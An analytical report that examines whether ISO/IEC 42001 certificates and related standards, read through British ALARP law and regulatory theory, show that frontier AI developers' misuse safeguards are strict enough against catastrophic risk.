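# Management-system standards and technical standards as good practice for catastrophic AI risk

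## What counts as good practice, and three kinds of standard

A standard is a published document that sets requirements for a product, a service or the way an organisation runs itself. Engineers and regulators use standards to avoid arguing every case from scratch. If a boiler meets the relevant standard, for example, most questions about its safety are settled. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, can now cite standards too, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. It is published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

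Anyone who assesses such a company will eventually hear that its safeguards follow recognised standards. Does following those standards make the safeguards good enough?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI model causes, or helps someone cause, harm to very large numbers of people, for instance by guiding the production of a biological weapon. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that prevents or limits harm from a model, such as a filter on dangerous requests, monitoring, or access controls. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. British safety law has dealt for decades with how an assessor decides what counts as good practice in mines and chemical plants, and its reasoning applies fairly well to AI.

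### Relevant good practice

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work activities in Great Britain. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires whoever creates such a risk, the duty-holder, to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and mostly lets the duty-holder choose how. Risk specialists describe the same duty as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Inspectors can find it difficult to judge whether a duty-holder has done this, and in most cases they decide by comparing the duty-holder's measures with relevant good practice.

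HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has judged to satisfy the law "when applied to a particular relevant case in an appropriate manner". A duty-holder who cites a standard must therefore still show that it fits the hazard and that the company has applied it properly. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE expects much of the discussion with duty-holders to be about these two points.

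Approved Codes of Practice count as good practice and have a special legal status. A company on trial that did not follow the relevant code will lose unless it can show that it complied with the law some other way, while a company that followed the code has done enough on the matters the code covers. HSE's own guidance also counts. HSE may also recognise guidance from other government departments or trade bodies, standards from ISO, IEC and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and unwritten practices that are well established in an industry. An ISO standard on AI could therefore qualify in principle, but HSE would have to judge it first, whereas EU law attaches a presumption of conformity to certain standards.

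HSE sets conditions for that judgement. The document must be based on an assessment of the risk to individuals and society, the cost of the proposed measures, and the level of risk control they achieve. It must put removing a hazard ahead of containing it, and physical controls at the source ahead of procedures and protective equipment. It must also state clearly when it applies. HSE has not applied this order of preference to AI models, but it translates easily enough. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen would be preferable to one that has learned but sits behind a filter, and either would be preferable to an instruction to staff to look out for misuse. A management-system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation plans and checks an activity without fixing the result, will have difficulty meeting the condition about the level of risk control because it specifies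 no level.

Under British law, frontier developers can't create good practice simply by all doing the same thing, because HSE warns that a universal practice in an industry may not be good practice. Inspectors also should not make other firms match the strictest one until HSE has evaluated the stricter control and recognised it as good practice. HSE uses the separate term "best practice" for measures above the legal minimum. Similar frontier safety frameworks at several companies are therefore evidence of what companies do, but someone still has to judge whether it is enough. That judgement has to be repeated, because HSE treats good practice as something that changes with technology, cost and knowledge of the hazard, and frontier models change within months.

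### When good practice runs out

HSE does not normally accept less protection than current good practice would provide, and a duty-holder who prefers another method must show that it leaves the risk no greater. Following good practice is often enough for ordinary hazards, but it may not be enough for high hazards, which HSE describes as those that could harm large numbers of people in a single event. If good practice does not fully cover the circumstances, the duty-holder has to review its accident scenarios, comply with whatever good practice applies, ask what else would reduce the risk, and then do whatever part of that is reasonably practicable. HSE gives much the same instruction for a new technology that has no relevant good practice.

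HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for industrial sites with major accident hazards, allows an operator to rest its case on codes, standards and established good practice only if it has first shown that the risk is "broadly acceptable", the lowest of HSE's three bands of risk. The codes must also be up to date and relevant to the operation. The first condition would be awkward for a frontier developer, because a developer that cites a standard usually wants to use it to show that the risk is low.

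The test for further measures comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith put the risk on one scale and, on the other, the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner can refuse a measure only by showing a gross disproportion between the two. Let *C* be the cost of a measure and *B* the value of the risk it removes. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends the measure if *B* is greater than *C*. Under the British test the duty-holder must adopt it unless

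*C / B > k*, where *k* is greater than 1.

HSE calls *k* the proportion factor and offers no formula for it. HSE believes that *k* should rise with the size of the risk, though it concedes that there is no authoritative case law on the point. Whether a cost is grossly disproportionate has to be argued except in extreme cases. For example, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't.

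Some of the accounting rules would matter a good deal to an AI company. A particular duty-holder's ability to afford a measure is irrelevant. Lost productivity counts as a cost (HSE's example is a guard that makes a machine less efficient), so by analogy a developer could count the legitimate customers whom an over-cautious filter turns away. When weighing a measure's benefits, HSE gives extra weight to preventing accidents that kill many people at once, reasoning that society minds one accident with ten deaths more than ten accidents with one death each.

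*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It argues that ALARP eases a problem in conventional risk assessment, where the severity term appears to be infinite if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Taken literally, the arithmetic doesn't support this, because with an infinite loss in *B*, no finite cost is ever disproportionate. The developer would have to adopt every measure anyone can think of, a reading that HSE lists among the fallacies about ALARP. The test needs a bounded estimate of the harm before it can rule out any measure. When consequences are high, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operational practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. That seems sensible for AI as well,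 but the assessor must then ask what sound engineering of a safeguard looks like, and a young technology may not have an agreed answer.

All this applies to frontier developers only by analogy. HSE says its approach to AI is still in development, and its examples concern machinery, functional safety and the use of AI in the sectors it already regulates. HSE (2025) also calls its 2001 guidelines for inspectors "historical" and is reviewing them. The underlying ideas look more durable than the wording. HSE still relies on its framework of risk bands and reports no change in its principles, and the British government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* treats ALARP as the nuclear industry's everyday term for its legal duty.

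### Prescribed technology, required performance, required management

Whether a standard could serve as good practice for a safeguard depends heavily on what kind of thing it requires. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides an organisation's activity into planning, acting and output, and classifies rules by the stage at which they intervene, a scheme that also works for standards. A technology-based rule prescribes the equipment or the steps. A performance-based rule sets a required result and leaves the means open. A management-based rule requires the organisation to plan and to control its own risks.

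| Kind of rule | Everyday example | A possible version for an AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed technology | Every car must have seat belts | Every request must pass through a filter for weapons-related content |
| Required performance | Workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical must stay below a limit | No more than a stated share of skilled attacks may get past the filter |
| Required management | A meat plant must analyse its hazards and control them under its own plan | The developer must assess misuse risks, choose safeguards and review them |

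A technical standard, in the usual sense of a standard for a product or safeguard, can prescribe a technology or require a level of performance. Management-system standards are in the bottom row.

Under the American food-safety rules known as HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), a meat processor identifies the hazards at each stage of production, finds the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point, monitors it and corrects any deviation. This management rule leaves the choice of limits to the processor, so two plants with different limits can both have compliant plans. But the government can also check the output. Its inspectors may take their own samples, and a firm that ships contaminated food can be in violation even if its paperwork is in order.

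Other management rules have no such backstop. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but does not require them to carry the plans out. Coglianese and Lazer model when such a rule can work. Suppose planning costs a firm *C<sub>p</sub>*, and carrying out the plan brings a payoff *M* that the firm learns only after it has planned. Without regulation, the firm plans if the expected payoff *E(M)* exceeds *C<sub>p</sub>*, and carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive. If only the planning is not worthwhile to the firm, a duty to plan is enough, because the firm will then choose to act on the plan. If neither step is worthwhile to the firm, the regulator has to enforce both, and Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case. Safeguards against catastrophe seem to be a plausible example, because the developer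 bears the cost of a strict filter while most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

According to Coglianese and Lazer, whether to choose a management rule depends on what the government can know. Performance rules work if officials can measure the result, or a close proxy for it, at reasonable cost. Technology rules suit a sector in which firms operate alike and techniques stay stable. If neither condition holds, management rules are the remaining option, and they at least leave decisions to the people who know most about the risks. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI meets neither condition because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for fixed designs or uniform performance tests. Regulators seem to have reached a similar view. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), nearly all Western regulation of AI up to then was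 management-based.

The argument is persuasive for AI as a whole but weaker for a single safeguard. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for AI with a narrow purpose, such as an assisted braking system in a car, and say only that such tests will be "more difficult" for general-purpose models because their uses vary so much. A filter against requests for help with biological weapons runs on a general-purpose model, but it has only one job and in that respect is closer to the braking system. Measurement is the harder obstacle, because nobody can wait for catastrophes to happen in order to count them. A performance standard for the filter would need a proxy that tracks the real danger. Whether one exists is an empirical question, so performance standards should not be ruled out in advance.

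### Conformity, certification and accreditation

A developer may also offer a certificate, but the vocabulary of certification misleads people. Conformity means only that something meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's standard vocabulary, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that specified requirements have been met, and a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation, which may be detailed or general. Conformity is therefore only as demanding as the requirement. For example, an organisation that promises to review its risks once a year conforms by doing so.

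Who makes the statement also matters. ISO/IEC calls a company's own statement that it conforms a declaration. Certification is a statement by a third party, which must be independent of the company and have no interest as a user of the thing it assesses. An internal audit by an outside consultant who acts for the company and under its control is still a first-party activity. Every such statement also has a scope, so a certificate for a company's management system differs from a certificate for its filter, even if both carry the same logo.

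An accreditation body attests that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. It does not assess the certifier's client, and certifiers are not required to be accredited. ISO issues no certificates, so "certified by ISO" is always wrong. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which oversaw accreditation internationally, closed on 1 January 2026, according to a notice on IAF's *Resources for Conformity Assessment*, and Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has taken over its role.

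If an accredited certifier confirms that a developer conforms to a standard, the accreditation is a reason to trust the certifier, and the certificate is a reason to believe that the developer meets the standard's requirements. But checking conformity, however carefully, cannot establish whether those requirements are strict enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### The adequacy test

For any standard that a developer cites, the assessor can ask: does the standard say whether this safeguard, against this threat, is enough?

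The question is whether meeting a standard shows that a particular safeguard is enough against a particular threat. Evidence about the company in general does not answer it. The threat must be specified because a filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a trained virologist with a month to spare. Deciding what is enough requires risk criteria, the stated rules for judging whether a risk is acceptable, and these must set a level that the safeguard can fail to reach. A standard that requires the developer to set its own level does not show that the safeguard is enough. A standard that requires a filter does so only if somebody has shown that filters of that kind hold against that attacker. A performance standard is the most likely to do so, provided that the level is justified and the test resembles the attack.

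A standard that fails the test may still describe part of the minimum that a competent developer should meet. The developer then has to support the rest of its case with evidence about the safeguard itself.

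## Reading an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that builds, sells or only uses AI systems. A joint committee of ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. Several national bodies have since adopted it word for word, including the Bureau of Indian Standards in *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The stated benefit of conforming is modest, in that an organisation "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability" for its role in AI systems. The European body CEN adopted the text in March 2026 (iTeh Standards, *Information technology*), but the EU asked for separate standards to support the AI Act.

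In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks advice. An auditor can take the clauses in numerical order, checking at each one who decides how much risk may remain once the organisation has done what the clause requires.

### Scope and policy

Under clause 4, the organisation works out its context, which covers what its AI systems are for, what role it plays in them, and who its interested parties are. Interested parties include anyone its decisions can affect, so the potential victims of a biological attack are interested parties of a company whose model could help the attacker. But the organisation decides which of its interested parties' requirements its management system will address.

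The organisation then documents the boundary of its management system, called the scope, and the requirements apply only inside it. If the organisation belongs to a larger entity, the standard defines "organization" as only the part inside the scope, and "top management" as the people who direct that part. A company can therefore certify one product line and meet every requirement about top management through the head of that line. The executives who decide when to release a new model may never come up in the audit.

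Clause 5.2 requires an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose, gives a framework for setting objectives, and commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving its management system. If a law or contract fixed the share of dangerous requests that a filter may miss, a certified developer's commitment to applicable requirements would cover that figure. Without such a law or contract, the company sets the figure itself. The standard's guidance suggests that the policy should reflect how much risk the organisation is willing to take.

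### Risk criteria and risk assessment

For anyone judging safeguards, clause 6.1.1 is the most important in the standard. It requires the organisation to establish and maintain risk criteria that help it tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The clause contains no figure, scale, or severity of harm above which a risk becomes unacceptable, so an organisation with lax criteria still passes.

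Clause 6.1.2 requires a process for assessing risks. The organisation identifies the risks that help or hinder its AI objectives, which it sets itself. It estimates how likely each risk is and the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, then works out a level for the risk and compares that level with its criteria. A developer with no objective about biological misuse has no obvious reason to record that risk here, although the impact assessment required by clause 6.1.4 should identify it.

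A developer must estimate a risk's likelihood only "where applicable". This is sensible, because there is no track record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate a frequency. It also lets a developer assess a catastrophic risk without committing to a probability, in which case its risk criteria can hardly include one.

The clause gives the auditor some grounds to object, because it requires the process to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when the organisation repeats it. If a developer rates the risk of misuse as low because it assumes, without testing, that its filter works, an auditor could fairly object that the result is not valid. But the auditor would be objecting to the developer's reasoning, not to the level of risk it accepts. A developer that tests its filter properly, finds that it misses one request in ten and declares this acceptable has produced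 a valid result.

### Risk treatment and the 38 controls

ISO/IEC 42001 defines a control as any measure that maintains or changes a risk, and notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Under Clause 6.1.3, an organisation chooses how to treat each risk, determines the controls it needs, and compares them with the list in Annex A to check that it has not missed any. If the list is not enough, it adds further controls. It then writes a treatment plan, and the managers it has designated must approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

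Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups.

| Group | Number | What the organisation has to do, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Write an AI policy, fit it to other policies, review it |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Allocate roles, give people a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data, tools, computing resources and people behind a system |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess and document effects on individuals and society |
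| Life cycle | 9 | Set objectives, document the design, define tests, plan deployment, monitor, keep logs |
| Data | 5 | Manage how it acquires, checks, traces and prepares data |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Inform users, take reports of harm, plan how to communicate incidents |
| Use | 3 | Define responsible use and keep to the intended use |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities, check suppliers, consider customers' needs |

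Of the 38 controls, 25 require the organisation to document something, and none sets a numerical limit or mentions a misuse filter. The closest is control A.6.2.4, under which the organisation defines how it will verify and validate an AI system and specifies criteria for doing so. Annex B, which gives guidance on every control, suggests basing the evaluation on factors such as "acceptable error rates", with lower rates for uses that need more rigour. A dangerous request that gets past a filter is an error of this kind, so a maximum rate for such misses would naturally belong under this control. The organisation chooses that figure itself, and it can also ignore the suggestion, because it must consider the guidance in Annex B but need not justify departing from it.

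Control A.9.4 requires the organisation to ensure that people use the AI system as intended. Under the guidance, this means following the system's instructions, monitoring its operation and keeping logs. That is less demanding than the control's literal wording, which would require the organisation to prevent all misuse, and no developer with a large public service could promise that.

ISO/IEC 42001 also covers security only lightly. According to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an unsigned reference page, the standard leaves technical security controls to ISO/IEC 27001, the management-system standard for information security. Consistent with this, Annex A has no control for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, though the guidance lists model theft among the threats to consider when documenting a design. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without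 the developer's filter, so an assessor needs separate evidence that the weights are protected.

An organisation can leave out some of the 38 controls, but it must produce a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* stresses that organisations choose controls according to their own risks. An organisation may exclude a control because, for example, the risk assessment found it unnecessary or no outside rule requires it. The exclusion can cover the whole organisation or one AI system.

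Excluding a control is often harmless. A hospital that buys finished AI products has little use for a control on preparing training data, and a frontier developer would struggle to persuade an auditor that it needs no testing at all. But the reason for an exclusion usually depends on the developer's own risk assessment, which relies on the developer's own criteria. An auditor who finds the reasoning consistent therefore has few grounds to refuse the exclusion.

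The statement of applicability is more informative than the certificate because it shows which controls the developer left out, why, and whether it added any for dangerous misuse. The standard requires a developer to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so outsiders have no firm right to see them. Some companies publish the statement anyway, including the German software company SAP, whose statement compares its controls with Annex A.

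### Impact assessment, operation and review

An assessment under clause 6.1.4 should identify catastrophic risks even if the company's objectives don't mention them. The clause requires the organisation to determine how an AI system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse" could affect individuals, groups and societies. By now a frontier developer could hardly call help with biological weapons unforeseeable. The guidance on societal impact also recommends analysing how people might misuse a system, but its examples are greenhouse gases, deepfakes in elections, biased criminal justice and accidents with self-driving cars, not attacks with mass casualties.

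The organisation must document the result of its impact assessment and take it into account in the risk assessment. The standard does not require it to withhold a model, whatever the result. If an impact assessment found that a model could help to kill a million people, the organisation would have to consider that finding in its risk assessment, compare it with its risk criteria, and have a manager accept the risk that remains after treatment.

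Clause 8 covers operation and requires more than paperwork. The organisation must implement its risk treatment plan and verify that it works, monitor its controls, and consider corrective action if they fall short. It must also repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes occur, so a developer that puts a much more capable model behind an old filter can't rely on last year's assessment.

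The standard defines "effectiveness" as the extent to which the organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. A filter therefore counts as effective if it does what the organisation planned, even if the organisation planned for it to do very little.

Clause 9 likewise requires the organisation to evaluate its performance but lets it determine what to measure, how and when. Davies remarks on this freedom in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a practitioner's guide to the standard, and calls the text "light on detail". Internal auditors check at planned intervals whether the management system conforms to the standard and to the organisation's own requirements. Top management then reviews the results, along with trends in monitoring and in past failures, and decides what to improve. Clause 10 requires the organisation to find the cause of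 any nonconformity (an unmet requirement) and correct it.

This is a loop in which the company plans, acts, measures and corrects. A developer that runs the loop honestly will probably notice when its filter begins to fail, but it judges failure by the criteria it wrote at the start.

### Whether ISO/IEC 23894 supplies the missing level

A note to clause 6.1.1 refers readers to other documents for help in deciding how much risk to take. One of them is ISO/IEC 23894:2023, which gives guidance on AI risk management. It adapts ISO 31000, a general guideline for identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks in any kind of organisation. Both documents use "should", which marks a recommendation. They contain no requirements for a certifier to check an organisation against, so nobody can hold an accredited certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 23894. A developer that claims to be "aligned"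 with it is declaring for itself that it follows voluntary guidance.

The guidance is useful mainly for finding risks that a general method would miss. It covers in more detail a set of risk sources that Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 lists briefly. They are:

- a complex environment, such as the open road for a self-driving car;
- a lack of transparency and explainability;
- the level of automation;
- machine learning itself, including poor or deliberately poisoned data;
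- hardware faults;
- problems over the life cycle, from design flaws to missing maintenance;
- the maturity of the technology, which brings unknowns when it is new and complacency when it is old.

These are mostly ways in which a system can malfunction. The list doesn't include a user who deliberately uses a well-functioning model to do great harm. The list is explicitly non-exhaustive, so a developer can add such a user, but Annex C doesn't suggest doing so. The annex's description of safety is similarly limited. It covers whether a system endangers life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions", while an attacker looks for conditions outside those defined.

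ISO/IEC 23894 also describes how an organisation can analyse effects on itself, individuals and societies within one process. It offers considerations for deciding how much risk to accept but leaves the decision to the organisation. The certificate refers to the standard, and the standard refers to this guidance, but the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

### Developers A and B

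A hypothetical case shows how much can hide behind one certificate. Developers A and B both run a filter against requests for help with biological weapons, and each receives 10,000 such requests a year. A's risk criteria accept a filter that blocks 90% of them. B's criteria require 99.9%. Each filter performs exactly as its developer requires. If *N* is the number of dangerous requests and *b* the share that the filter blocks, the number that get through is *N*(1 − *b*):

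- at A, 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 a year;
- at B, 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 a year.

The difference is clearer when an attacker tries repeatedly. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − *b*<sup>*n*</sup>. Over ten attempts, the attacker has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once at A and about a 1% chance at B. These figures only illustrate the gap, because real attackers learn from their failures and developers ban suspicious accounts.

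Developers A and B can both conform to ISO/IEC 42001. Each has risk criteria, a repeatable assessment, a statement of applicability, test results that meet its own target, and a manager's signed acceptance of the remaining risk. An auditor who follows the clauses will find every required item at both.

Now suppose that B's filter slips to 99.5%. It lets through 50 requests a year, while A's lets through 1,000. B has missed its target, so it must consider corrective action, and the auditor can record a nonconformity if B ignores the shortfall. A has nothing to correct. A developer that mainly wants a clean audit therefore has some reason to set an easy target.

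A good auditor would probably ask how management arrived at the 90% figure, and might raise a finding if nobody could explain it or if the impact assessment had left out misuse altogether. But if A explains that a stricter filter would turn away too many legitimate biologists, and that it has weighed the harm and accepts it, the auditor may think this reckless and still have no grounds for a finding. They would need to name a requirement that A had failed to meet, and no such requirement exists unless a law, a contract or A's own policy sets a stricter figure.

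The same caution applies to clean audit results. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* (2026) reports that an independent auditor recertified Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work, and found no nonconformities or points for improvement. This suggests that Microsoft runs its management system well, but readers can't tell from it whether Microsoft's criteria are closer to A's or to B's.

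### What the certifier does

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what the organisation must do. It does not cover certification arrangements, as Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* the standard points out. The general rules for certifiers are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to all types of management system.

An initial audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the documents, including the scope, the policy, the risk criteria and the statement of applicability, and judges whether the organisation is ready. In the second, the auditor checks whether people do what the documents describe, mostly by interviewing them and sampling records. For A's filter, that could mean asking for the latest test report, checking that the result reached 90%, and finding the signature of the manager who accepted it. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the auditor to attack the filter.

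The organisation must correct serious nonconformities before it receives a certificate, but a credible plan to correct minor ones is normally enough. The certificate usually lasts three years. The certifier checks part of the system in a surveillance audit at least once a year and carries out a fuller audit before renewal. A frontier developer can release several models between audits. It must reassess its risks when it makes a significant change, but the certifier may not review that reassessment until months after the public has begun using the new model.

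A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in 2025. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says it sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Those requirements apply to the certifier, so they do not narrow the gap between A and B.

Accreditation is optional for certifiers, but Davies advises companies to use a certifier registered with the national accreditation body. Linford & Company, an American audit firm, says in *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* that it is not yet accredited for this standard and that no certificate under its scheme counts as accredited until it is. CEPA reports that Britain's national accreditation body approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026.

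### What the scope line can leave out

The certificate states which activities, products or services it covers, usually in a sentence or two. Gauthier and Leist write in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate covers Granite, the company's open family of language models for businesses. It does not cover IBM's other AI work. One of Microsoft's certificates covers Azure AI Foundry Models, part of its cloud platform, and Security Copilot, an assistant for security teams.

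A scope line can also leave out the company that made the model. Microsoft 365 Copilot runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 by default and offers Anthropic's Claude models as an option. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft reviews outside model providers for security and privacy before it adds their models. Annex A's control on suppliers calls for this kind of process. An auditor of Copilot can examine that review, but OpenAI's training of GPT-5 and any tests it ran for dangerous knowledge fall under OpenAI's own management system.

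A certificate whose scope is a company's commercial products may not cover a trained model that only the company's staff use. Thieves could steal such a model, and employees could misuse it, so this period of internal use may be as important for catastrophic risk as the public release. An assessor should check that the scope includes it.

A certificate's scope can also grow. Microsoft widened the Copilot certificate from two AI systems to three when it added Copilot Studio. An assessor should read the current certificate, since an old press release may describe a different scope.

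### Which developers hold one

Bologa, writing for CEPA, names six certificate holders in 2026: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. She says AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained certification only for parts of their AI operations, and cautions that Anthropic's certificate does not guarantee that Claude won't be misused. Her list, which may not be complete, does not include Meta, xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developers.

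Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier labs to have one. Schellman, accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, issued the certificate. Anthropic describes what was certified only as "our AI management system", and its entry in a public register of such credentials, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), gives no scope either. The place to look for the exact wording is the certificate itself, which the announcement says is on the company's Trust Center. Anthropic also says that its system includes "rigorous testing and monitoring". The standard requires the company to evaluate and monitor, but lets Anthropic decide how rigorously.

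It is less clear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI says that it "maintains" an ISO/IEC 42001 management system covering its consumer and business AI products and models. In the same list, it says that it maintains *certifications* for information security and privacy, but it does not use that word for the AI standard. The difference could matter because an organisation can run a management system according to ISO/IEC 42001 without being certified. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table from July that matches products to audit programmes, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, and the introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four other ISO certifications.

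However, CEPA counts OpenAI among the holders. StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), a page from a small tracker of company credentials, records that the portal listed ISO/IEC 42001 certification on 10 June 2026. OpenAI probably holds a certificate, but its statement includes neither the certifier nor a date, so an assessor who needs to rely on the certificate should ask to see it.

| Company | What the certificate or claim covers | Certifier and date, where known |
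|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Our AI management system" | Schellman; announced 13 January 2025 |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models | – |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, later also Copilot Studio | An independent auditor; first certified March 2025, recertified by May 2026 |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Mastermind |
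| IBM | Granite language models | Schellman |
| Google Cloud and AWS | Parts of their AI operations | – |

OpenAI's description is the broadest of those that name what they cover, because it includes models as well as products. Even so, an assessor could not learn from it the figure that separates A from B, and would have to ask the developer for its risk criteria on catastrophic misuse, the statement of applicability, the latest results for each safeguard, and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. A certified developer should be able to produce these quickly, because the standard requires it to have criteria, keep records of its risk treatment and obtain management's approval. If the developer refuses, the assessor knows only that it has set some level of acceptable risk.

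## Checking whether certification goes with safer operation

A certificate can be a sign of safer operation even if the standard doesn't set a required level of safety. Companies that apply for certification may already be more careful than others, or the yearly audits may make them more careful. Statistics can show whether certified workplaces have fewer accidents, and researchers have had time to collect them for the older management-system standards.

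Two different things could produce a gap between certified and uncertified firms. Let *A<sub>c</sub>* be the accident rate at certified firms, *A<sub>u</sub>* the rate at uncertified firms, and *A<sub>0</sub>* the rate that the certified firms would have had without the certificate. Then

*A<sub>c</sub>* − *A<sub>u</sub>* = (*A<sub>c</sub>* − *A<sub>0</sub>*) + (*A<sub>0</sub>* − *A<sub>u</sub>*).

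The first bracket is the effect of certification and the second is self-selection. Nobody can observe *A<sub>0</sub>*, so a study can be no more reliable than its estimate of *A<sub>0</sub>*. A company choosing between two suppliers can use the whole gap, because it doesn't care why the certified supplier is safer. A government that wants to make certification compulsory should use only the first bracket, because firms that have to certify haven't selected themselves.

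Two of the better studies concern workplace safety. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a safety-management standard and the basis for today's ISO 45001. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) studied a Canadian safety certificate called the Certificate of Recognition. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined ISO 14001, an environmental-management standard. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined ISO 9001, a quality-management standard, and an earlier version (Levine and Toffel, 2008) contains the results on injuries. *Are management-based regulations effective* (Bennear, 2007) looked at laws instead of certificates. In the 1990s, these laws required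 factories in 14 American states to review their processes and plan how to reduce the risk from toxic chemicals.

| Study | Groups compared | Treatment of self-selection | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | US workplaces with and without OHSAS 18001, certification records from 1995 to 2016 | Matching, then a comparison of changes over time | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
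| McLeod and Macpherson | 14,377 certified and 11,338 uncertified firms in Alberta, 2000 to 2015 | Matching, then a comparison of changes over time | Lost-time injury rate fell 14% more, disabling injury rate 3% more |
| Potoski and Prakash | 151 certified and 3,558 uncertified US facilities under the Clean Air Act | A statistical model of which facilities join | About 7 percentage points less time in breach of the rules |
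| Levine and Toffel | Adopters and non-adopters among nearly 1,000 companies in California | Matching | Injury rates fell slightly, total injury costs did not |
| Bennear | Just over 31,000 US plants, inside and outside the 14 states | Plants had no choice, because the rules were compulsory | Larger falls in toxic releases |

### Who applies for a certificate

Safer workplaces seem to seek safety certification. Viswanathan and colleagues found that sites certified to OHSAS 18001 already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable sites before they were certified. A buyer comparing a certified American factory with an uncertified one, and knowing nothing else about them, would have had some reason to prefer the certified one.

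The pattern for ISO 14001 is different. Potoski and Prakash estimated that a facility had about a 1% chance of joining by the end of 2001 if it had either complied with the air-pollution rules throughout 1995 and 1996 or been in breach throughout, and nearly a 2% chance if it had been in breach about half the time. They suggest that middling facilities had the most to gain from a better reputation. Facilities that government inspectors visited often were also more likely to join. Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, raise the possibility that heavy polluters certify to relieve public pressure and get fewer inspections.

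So the second bracket can be positive or negative. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms overstates the effect of certification if careful firms are more likely to seek it, and understates it if firms with problems to fix are.

### What changes after certification

To estimate the effect of OHSAS 18001, Viswanathan and colleagues paired certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in the two groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups had 100 injuries a year beforehand, and that injuries fell to 90 in the uncertified group and 72 in the certified group. The 90 stands in for *A<sub>0</sub>*, and 72 is 20% below it, the size of the effect they report. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work fell by 24%.

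This is good evidence by the standards of the field, though matching can only account for differences the researchers can observe. If a new plant manager tightened safety and applied for a certificate in the same year, the researchers might attribute the manager's improvements to certification. The certification records came from an association of certifiers, according to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*, but the injury figures came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which makes the certifiers' involvement less worrying.

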